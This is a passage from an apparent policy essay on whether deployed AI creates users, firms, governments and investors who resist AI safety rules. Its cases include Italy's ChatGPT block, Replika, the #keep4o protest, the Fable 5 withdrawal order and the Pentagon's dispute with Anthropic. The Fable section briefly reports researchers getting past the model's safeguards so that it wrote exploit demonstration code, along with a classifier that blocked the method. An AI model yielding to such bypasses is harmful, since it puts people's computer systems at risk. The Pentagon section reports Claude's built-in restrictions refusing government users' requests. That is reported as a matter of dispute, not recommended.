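The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky checked this against records from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italian programmers' output with the change in nearby countries where ChatGPT still worked, to cancel out anything that affected all the countries equally.

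In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 professional programmers. Their first results suggested a sharp but brief drop in software releases among those who belonged to a company or other organisation. About 24 in every 1,000 of these programmers normally published a release (a finished version of a program that others can install) on a given day. In Italy, that figure fell by about 12 per 1,000 in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no clear change.

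The two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced this paper with a larger study of over 36,000 GitHub users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They found that losing ChatGPT had no systematic effect on experienced programmers' total output, though these programmers did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without it, and the quality of their work rose. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong about code. In another study that they cite, 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

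*Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, reports that Italian users' productivity fell 8.7% in the first week. The studies measure output differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they offer little evidence that programmers suffered a large and lasting loss. The complaints may still have been sincere. People will resist a rule if they believe it does them a lot of harm, even if their output hardly changes.

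ChatGPT was also new in 2023 and much less capable than today's AI. Programmers now use AI for far more of their work, so a similar block would probably disrupt them more.

Many Italians seem to have evaded the block. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the block and returned to normal afterwards. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper also found more use of Tor, a program for browsing anonymously. People who can evade a rule in a few minutes, like the Australian children who kept their social media accounts, have little reason to campaign against it. A bank or hospital can't tell its staff to evade the law, so organisations have more reason than individuals to try to change the rule.

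Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the block disproportionate within days. But the regulator was independent, and it restored access to ChatGPT only after OpenAI had responded to its concerns, including by letting people object to the use of their data for training. The block was therefore at least a partial success for the regulator.

### Companions that users couldn't replace

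Replika is an app that gives each user a chatbot companion, which many treat as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the change as a natural experiment. Users felt that their companion had become someone else, and some mourned it as they might a person. In March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. This was grandfathering by a private company, and it divided users as the claim about AI predicts, by exempting those who had already formed an attachment from a restriction that new customers had to accept.

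Replika users had reacted similarly to changes that had nothing to do with safety. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) examines what they wrote on Reddit, including 866 records about companions losing their memory or continuity. The word "reset" appears 315 times. When an update in December 2020 wiped users' history with their companions, they felt grief more than inconvenience. Some had spent months or years training their companion through conversation and settings.

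This weakens one reason to doubt that AI users will resemble pensioners. Most customers who lose a model can switch to a rival's, but a rival can't supply a companion that remembers the last three years. Users who switch lose the relationship they spent that time building. A fairly mild limit on the companion's behaviour may therefore feel to these users like losing it entirely, even though the app keeps running.

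### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but some users became attached to it too. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT without warning. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described a practical dependence, such as having built it into their work. About a third expressed at least one of these, and 6% expressed both. Many posts objected to losing the choice, including one by a user who wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to".

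The shares suggest that attachment contributed more to the protest than practical dependence did. But they cover only posts from people who cared enough to use the hashtag, so they don't show how the average ChatGPT user felt. They also leave out any complaints that businesses relying on GPT-4o made directly to OpenAI.

The protesters' descriptions of their loss may not be reliable either. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless", but concludes from a clinical assessment that empathy was not what had changed between the models. The users may have noticed something that the assessment missed. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about the general rule that users are good judges of what a product gives them.

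Early in 2026, OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o, announcing that the model would leave ChatGPT in February. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. Some protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. By then, families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, so keeping the model was also risky.

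The two attempts suggest that a gradual withdrawal is easier than a sudden one. Paying users had six months to try the newer models while they could still use the old one, and only the most attached still objected at the end. A government could phase a system out the same way, but only if the danger develops slowly enough to allow it.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, warns that attachment could produce resistance fast enough to shorten the time available for controlling AI. This is close to the claim that deployment creates groups that resist later safety rules, but the evidence comes from people objecting to a company's product decision. Someone who is furious with OpenAI for removing a model may not oppose a law that limits what OpenAI can do.

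Some protesters seem to have wanted more control over the company. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts by theme, with 11% under collective action and nearly 10% under user rights and AI governance. Users also discussed how much notice a company should give before retiring a model, and whether it should keep old versions available. Dependence on AI could therefore create support for a law that protects access. Such a law would regulate AI companies more strictly, but a compulsory notice period might make it harder to withdraw a dangerous model quickly.

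### Australia's proposal on emotional intimacy

Australia may soon provide a more direct test, because its government wants to restrict the kind of product that Replika's users defended. Its Digital Duty of Care bill would ban chatbots that seek to establish "emotional intimacy" with users, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'*. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 October 2026, and the government hoped the Senate would pass it before the end of the year.

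Critics called the bill an "Orwellian" system of censorship. This is weak evidence that users attached to companion chatbots have organised, because the complaint is about free expression and the bill also covers social media, games and other apps. People who have never used a companion chatbot could object on the same grounds.

Many people might still feel that the ban affects them. TechRadar cites an American Psychological Association finding that 49% of adults talk to AI as if it were a friend. But thanking a chatbot is very different from mourning one, and the figure doesn't show how many people would object to losing the friendly manner. The lower house passed the bill even though companion apps had been popular for years. An exemption for existing companions, like the one Replika gave, would be one sign that attached users have political influence.

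### The order against Fable 5

The US government imposed the most abrupt withdrawal. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security organisations. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

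Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. It tested other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

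Security professionals objected within two days. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signatures on 15 June, and *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported nearly 150 by the next day. The signatories included security leaders from Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom.

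The cybersecurity executives argued that the order took the best tools away from people who defend computer systems, while China's models were only months behind. They also pointed out that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as Ortutay reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (2026).

These arguments are in tension, because if other models can do the same work, the order gives little protection, but defenders also lose little by switching. The signatories could reply that many models shared this particular weakness while Fable was better overall. Even so, the availability of substitutes reduced both the order's usefulness and the burden on users.

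The signatories had also had only three days to use Fable 5, so they could hardly have reorganised their work around it, trained staff on it or lost the ability to work without it. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge U.S. to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but a few days of wide access does not establish dependence. The signatories' stake was mainly in what they expected the models to do for them and in the precedent for future models.

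Their resistance was also narrower than opposition to safety rules in general. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they disagreed among themselves about whether governments should regulate AI at all, but agreed that any controls should follow a scientific assessment and an open, democratic process. The government's letter to Anthropic had given no details of the security concern, so even somebody who wanted strict regulation could reasonably have made this objection.

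The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The government kept the option of reimposing the order.

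Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which was a small drawback for users.

The open letter may have sped up the government's decision to reverse course, but the government first obtained a fix and several commitments, so counting this as a safety rule that users defeated would be misleading. The episode is better evidence that a government can withdraw a leading model at a few hours' notice, even when AI in general is widely used, though it is poor evidence about what would happen if the government tried to withdraw a model after two years.

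Users outside the United States had even less influence over the order. European users, like Airbnb's customers in New York, couldn't vote in the place where officials made the decision. Some European lawmakers called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to develop its own AI.

### Investors who accepted the order

Some of the investors who had fought milder AI rules accepted this one. In May 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently stepped down as President Trump's AI adviser, persuaded Trump not to sign a planned order on AI and cybersecurity. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build AI models, made similar calls. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing.

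On 13 June, Sacks defended a compulsory order against Anthropic. According to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's "reasonable safety request" to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks hoped that Fable would soon return. Anthropic considered the order a misunderstanding.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two other venture capitalists, backed Trump in 2024 partly because they disliked President Biden's approach to AI. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile opinion piece, found no public sign after the Fable order that they regretted their support, but their silence doesn't prove that they approved of the order.

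Techdirt argues that such investors care more about access to the president than about policy. Horowitz's comments from 2024 suggest a more charitable explanation. He said that governments should regulate AI once real problems appeared, but not in anticipation of them. The Fable order responded to a specific weakness, so someone could consistently support it and oppose general testing requirements. Competition may also matter, because an order against one developer doesn't hurt its rivals' investors and may bring their companies customers.

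Some people who disliked regulation opposed it in this case too. Adam Thierer, of the libertarian R Street Institute, objected that the government could now make companies withdraw models to satisfy particular officials (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*).

Industry resistance therefore depends partly on who imposes a rule, whom it hurts, and whether companies dare to object. By late June the government had also pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, and AI executives wanted formal rules to replace such improvised decisions. But according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), some were afraid to push for them because the White House might retaliate with more controls. The voice premise assumes that those with a stake will speak up, but even large companies may not.

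### What polls can tell us about users

Open letters and hashtags represent the people with the strongest feelings. Polls also include everyone else, and they suggest that most ordinary AI users want rules. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, 62% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week.

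Together, the two figures limit how far frequent users can differ from everyone else. Out of 100 adults, 80 want rules and 38 are not frequent users. Even if all 38 want rules, the other 42 supporters must be among the 62 frequent users, which is 68% of them. Support among frequent users could therefore be at most 32 percentage points below support among other people, and the real gap may be much smaller or run the other way. (The calculation is approximate, because it combines two surveys.)

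A committed minority of heavy AI users could matter politically and hardly show up in a national average. If 10% of adults depend heavily on AI, all of them could oppose rules and overall support could still be 80%. Pew's question also covers any contact with AI, so it includes people who barely think about it.

If a poll found that AI users were less keen on rules, that alone wouldn't show that using AI had changed their minds. Suppose there are equal numbers of young and older people, and 60% of the young and 80% of the older group want rules, whether or not they use AI. If 75% of the young and 25% of the older group use AI every day, support will be 65% among daily users and 75% among everyone else, a 10-point gap that comes entirely from age.

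Pollsters can adjust for age, education, income and party. Adjusting for attitudes that came before use is harder, since people who distrust AI are more likely both to avoid it and to want it regulated. Interviewing the same people before and after they start using AI would help, but an experiment would be better. Researchers could recruit 2,000 people who rarely use AI, give a random half of them a free subscription for a year, and compare the two groups' views on regulation at the end. The studies of #keep4o can't separate the effect of using AI from earlier attitudes, because they begin with people who were already protesting.

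The wording would matter too, because a person could favour something as vague as "rules for AI safety" and still be outraged if the government switched off their chatbot. A useful survey would have separate questions about withdrawing a model, testing new ones and limiting training. The question about withdrawal should also specify whether everyone else would lose access, since Bursztyn and colleagues found that this can reverse people's answers about social media.

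## Business customers, workers, localities and governments that rely on AI

Many groups benefit from AI without developing it or using it as a companion, including insurers that process claims with it, electricians who wire data centres, counties that tax those buildings, and armies. Those that already use AI would lose most if it were withdrawn. Construction workers, counties and investors are more threatened by a limit on training, because they depend on companies building more data centres.

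### European companies and the delay to the AI Act

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American workplaces now use AI. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. More than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expect to use AI within six months, while growth in use has slowed among those with fewer than ten. The business users with the most at stake are therefore often large firms, which should organise easily according to Olson's theory. Among EU companies with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat.

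European companies have already asked for relief from the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Developers of these systems must manage their risks, document how they work and allow for human oversight. Companies that use the systems have lighter duties.

On 3 July 2025, the heads of 46 companies and associations, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, asked the European Commission to pause key parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. Until then, lobbying against the Act had come mainly from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. A few signatories, such as the French developer Mistral, make AI models, but many of the others mainly want to use them. The letter came from the EU AI Champions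 Initiative, which Silicon Canals describes as a coalition of more than 120 industrial leaders and AI firms.

A letter from European companies, quoted in The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), complained that the rules endangered industries' ability "to deploy AI at the scale required by global competition". The complaint was mostly about AI that companies hoped to use in future, so it is weak evidence that they objected because of money they had already spent on AI.

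The Sun Malaysia reported that the companies wanted to pause the obligations for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and for high-risk systems. The first were due to start in August 2025. The Commission at first refused a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, and the general-purpose obligations began on time. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk obligations. The law firm Cooley notes that the delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those obligations would have applied.

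| High-risk systems | Examples | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Hiring tools, credit scoring, biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | Medical devices, machinery, lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies therefore got 16 of the 24 months they had wanted for stand-alone systems, and nothing for general-purpose models.

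Unfinished technical standards probably explain more of the delay than the letter does. These standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into steps a company can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to have them ready first. The Commission had also said in June 2025, before the letter, that it might pause the law if such tools were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). The outcome fits this explanation well. The obligations for general-purpose models, which received a code of practice a week after the letter, went ahead, while the high-risk obligations, which still lacked standards, were delayed.

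But late standards explain only part of the delay. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk obligations soon after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with the new dates only as a final deadline. The European Parliament and national governments chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they give companies the whole delay even if the standards arrive early.

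The United States had also been pressing the EU. Vice President JD Vance criticised its "excessive" regulation in February 2025. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the law, but it explains the details less well, because the obligations that bind American developers most directly started on time.

The case modestly supports the claim about deployment. The EU adopted the high-risk rules in 2024, when fewer companies used AI, and postponed them when more did, but the standards might have been late however many companies used it. The law that postponed the rules also tightened other parts of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited categories of AI and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office.

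The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the obligations begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A credit-scoring system that a bank installs in 2027 will probably be exempt from rules that would have covered it under the original timetable. Each extra month lets companies put more exempt systems into use, whether or not they lobbied for the delay.

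### Construction workers and other unions

Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. In June 2026 they estimated 212,000. They also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg points out that it would be a mistake to subtract the layoffs from the construction jobs, because the layoff count leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring, and the construction figure is an estimate of extra work, not a count of people.

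Construction jobs end when the building is finished. An electrician who has wired a data centre gains nothing from its continued operation and needs a new project. A rule that withdrew an AI model would therefore barely affect construction workers unless it discouraged new building, while a strict limit on training could leave them with fewer future projects. They have little invested in AI specifically, though, since the same electrician could wire a hospital if one were being built.

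Construction unions have mostly campaigned for particular projects. In December 2023, union members spoke in favour of a huge data centre development at a hearing in Prince William County, Virginia, that lasted more than 24 hours. Supporting these projects doesn't mean they oppose rules on AI models. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, includes construction unions, and in 2025 it opposed attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

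Other unions want limits on AI at work. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. The contract bound only the studios that signed it, and unions have found it harder to get laws. In 2025 California's legislature passed a union-backed bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly on the grounds that it would burden businesses using even innocuous tools. Business users do seem to have resisted this rule, and their existing use of the software was part of the argument against it.

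Yet Newsom had also vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck. California didn't yet allow such trucks on its public roads, so no trucking company there could have depended on them. The defeat of the unions backing the bills suggests that expected profits and a governor's wish to attract industry can defeat a rule before the technology is deployed.

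### Counties and towns with data centres

Local governments can restrict an industry even when they depend on it for revenue. Loudoun County, near Washington, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. They provide nearly half of its property tax revenue, which has allowed it to keep taxes on homes lower. But in March 2025 the county's board began requiring its approval for new data centres in certain areas where developers could previously build them without it. Residents had complained about noise, power lines and buildings close to their homes.

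The board could do this without losing existing revenue, because the data centres already built stayed open. A limit on training could reduce that revenue, because much of it comes from taxing the computers inside Loudoun's data centres, which lose value quickly. Suppose a county taxes computers at 4% of their assessed value, and assesses them at 50% of their cost in the first year but only 10% in the fifth. A data centre with $1 billion of new computers would pay $20 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth. If a rule led the owner to stop replacing the computers, the county would lose most of this revenue within a few years, even if the data centre stayed open.

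Places without that revenue have often refused to seek it:

- St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centre applications for a year in August 2025, after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's wells.
- The same month, Tucson's council unanimously refused to bring the site of a large data centre, Project Blue, into the city, which would have given it city water. The developer redesigned the project to use much less water and continued outside the city limits.
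- In Chandler, Arizona, the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema lobbied for a data centre and warned that the federal government might soon override local objections. The council rejected it unanimously in December 2025.
- Prince William County's board narrowly approved the development that construction unions had supported, but a judge cancelled the approval in August 2025 because the county had not given residents proper notice.

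Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, estimated that such disputes blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. Local votes still seemed to favour opponents in the November 2026 elections, judging by a Fortune headline rather than a count of votes. The headline, published afterwards, called one place "the one town in America that defied election trends" by voting for data centres.

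Most of the complaints in these fights concern electricity bills, water, noise and land, so they are weak evidence about whether residents want safer AI models. A warehouse that used as much power might provoke the same reaction. But the fights show that people don't reliably defend a project because it benefits their area. Those who live beside a proposed data centre can picture the noise, while the tax revenue is uncertain and would be shared with the whole county. There also seems to be no documented case of a county opposing a rule on AI models to protect its data centre revenue.

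### Investors and the wider economy

Companies worldwide are on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related equipment and buildings in 2026. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP, according to the Goldman figures in Lichtenberg's article. Spread over about four years, that would add roughly half a percentage point a year to growth. The contribution is probably smaller because the United States imports many of the chips and servers, and imports don't count towards its GDP.

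Some estimates make the economy look much more dependent on AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. He cautioned that growth would not have fallen by that much without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have invested more.

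Share prices give many more people a stake in AI. JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about 75% of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT appeared. Pension funds hold these shares on behalf of people who may never have used AI. Suppose a fund keeps 60% of its money in shares, a third of that in companies that depend on AI spending, and a safety rule cuts those companies' share prices by 15%. The fund loses 0.6 × 1/3 × 15% = 3% of its value. A saver with $100,000 would lose $3,000. Few savers would campaign over a loss that size or trace it to the rule. But a finance minister would notice, because the same 3% loss across millions of pensions could reduce consumer spending and tax revenue.

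At least one government has used this dependence to argue against state regulation of AI. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened this growth. He wanted a single federal standard to replace the states' laws, and the next month he ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court.

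This is the closest documented case, but it shows that politicians can oppose a rule by citing an economic interest that the rule hardly threatens. The state laws at issue included California's disclosure law for developers of the most advanced models. Complying with it would cost very little for a company that spends billions on data centres, and investment continued to rise after the law took effect in January 2026. A limit on training would threaten investment more, since a company that can't train larger models has less reason to build the largest data centres, and politicians could then make the same argument with better evidence.

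### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also use AI themselves, and they don't have to lobby anyone to keep it. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought to remove two safety restrictions from its contract with Anthropic. The restrictions barred it from using Anthropic's AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Although these were private contract terms, a law with the same content might meet some of the same resistance.

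The department had previously accepted both restrictions. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 under a policy that contained them. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a wider deployment, it demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two.

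The American military relied heavily on Claude, which was the only AI model on its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). After the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Anthropic asked the software contractor Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations with Anthropic, took it as a sign that the military could lose access during a future operation. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he describes the department's leaders realising that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

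This dependence gave the department a reason to fight the restrictions, but it also gave Anthropic bargaining power. A defence official told Axios (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026) that the department was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made two threats that were hard to reconcile: to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude because the country couldn't do without it.

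Anthropic still refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

The government's effort to stop using Claude gives some idea of how hard it is to leave a model. The Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies began removing Claude within days, but the military had built it into far more systems. Sources told Defense One (2026) that replacing it would take months, partly because the military would have to check that the new models worked as expected. The military continued to use Claude in the war with Iran. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report citing the BBC, says that the Defense Department had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, more than a month later than planned.

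Rival developers made it possible to replace a tool that officials had called indispensable in only seven months. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to supply AI for classified systems before the order, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), and OpenAI announced a similar deal within hours of the order. This fits the earlier argument that users can usually leave one model for another, but not AI in general. The Pentagon dealt with its dependence on Claude by finding more suppliers, but that would not have helped if a law had imposed the same two limits on all of them.

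Dependence on Claude probably made the department's dispute with Anthropic more urgent, without being its only cause. The department accepted the restrictions when it used Claude less and fought them once it relied on it, which is consistent with the claim about deployment, but its policy had also changed. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the right to "any lawful use", whether or not the military already depended on the supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their ordinary restrictions for military work on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The department might therefore have rejected Anthropic's terms even if it had never used Claude.

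### Whether the Pentagon was right to resist

The department's best argument was that the government, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful military uses of AI to allow. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of essential technology. Unlike an AI company, an elected government is accountable to voters for how it fights a war. But this is an argument against limits set by a company, and it would not apply if Congress put the same limits into law.

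Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. A developer is well placed to judge how reliable its model is. Anthropic has no special authority on questions of law and privacy, though the department was not neutral on them either, since it wanted the powers.

Courts have ruled both ways in the dispute. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin struck down the penalties imposed under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a designation under another law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that overly restricted models could dangerously fail during an important operation. Anthropic has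 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technical facts than on the law. Lin found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the two disputed restrictions existed only in writing. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both can be true, because a model's training may lead it to refuse a request even if its developer has no access to it. This suggests that lawmakers may face less military resistance to a limit enforced on officials than to one built into the model, because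 a limit on officials can't interrupt an operation.

The government wasn't united, either. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, for cyber defence. OpenAI's deal ended up closer to Anthropic's terms than the Pentagon had wanted. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI added limits on surveillance after criticism from its staff and the public.

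European governments avoided disputes over their own use of AI by securing concessions in the AI Act. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it gives public authorities until 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply. Governments won both concessions by 2024, before most of them relied on advanced AI, so they may resist limits on their own use even when those limits are proposed early.

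## AI companies in politics, and the opponents that deployment creates

Large AI developers would have reason to fight rules even if nobody used their products yet, so their influence supports the claim that deployment creates resistance only if wide use has increased that influence. Wide use could also have strengthened the developers' opponents.

### Lobbying since ChatGPT

The number of people who lobbied the US government on AI hardly changed from 2020 to 2022, then grew by 168% over the next three years. The growth came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These figures are from *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for the campaign group Public Citizen. The count includes lobbyists who worked on data centres or self-driving vehicles.

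| | Lobbyists working on AI | Anthropic's lobbying | OpenAI's lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | none | none |
| 2023 | 2,210 | $0.2 million | $0.3 million |
| 2024 | 3,101 | $0.7 million | $1.8 million |
| 2025 | 3,570 | $3.1 million | $3.0 million |
| First half of 2026 | | $3.5 million | $2.2 million |

digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Google and Microsoft spent about as much in early 2026 as in previous years. They already had large lobbying operations, while the two newer companies were still building theirs. Meta remained well ahead of both, with $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

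The timing fits the claim about deployment, but companies also lobby more when lawmakers propose more rules. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. A developer with no customers would still have reason to oppose some of them. The lobbying sums are also small enough that OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid them from investors' money.

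The growth in lobbying by other industries is harder to explain without deployment. Software companies accounted for only about 30% of the corporate lobbying that Tanglis and O'Grady found. The American Hospital Association and Walmart each had 28 AI lobbyists, and the medical device maker Medtronic had 30. The number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025.

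However, these organisations don't all want the same thing. The count includes News Corp, whose subsidiaries have sued an AI company for copying their articles. A hospital association might want developers to bear more of the liability when a diagnosis is wrong. The disclosures also don't distinguish a lobbyist who mentioned AI once from one who worked on nothing else. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that lobbying has throttled federal regulation, but they don't test whether Congress would have acted without it.

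OpenAI's position did change as its product spread. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but told senators in May 2025 that there was no need for it, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). The administration had also changed by then, and President Trump had repealed his predecessor's order on AI. Anthropic grew quickly over the same period but became more willing to support regulation.

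### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. They would probably have done so even if nobody had built anything on earlier models, because it threatened products they still hoped to develop.

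An earlier release had created other opponents of the bill. From 2023, Meta had let people download the weights of its Llama models, and start-ups had built products on them. More than 100 start-ups signed a letter against the bill. Hardly any of them could afford to spend $100 million training a model, so most of the bill's duties would never have applied to them. They feared that Meta would stop releasing models if it were held responsible for what others did with modified copies. American farmers similarly feared losing the weedkiller glyphosate because of lawsuits against its manufacturer.

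State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, tried to meet this objection. He limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer still controlled, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying somebody else's model. Many of the start-ups and their investors still opposed the bill.

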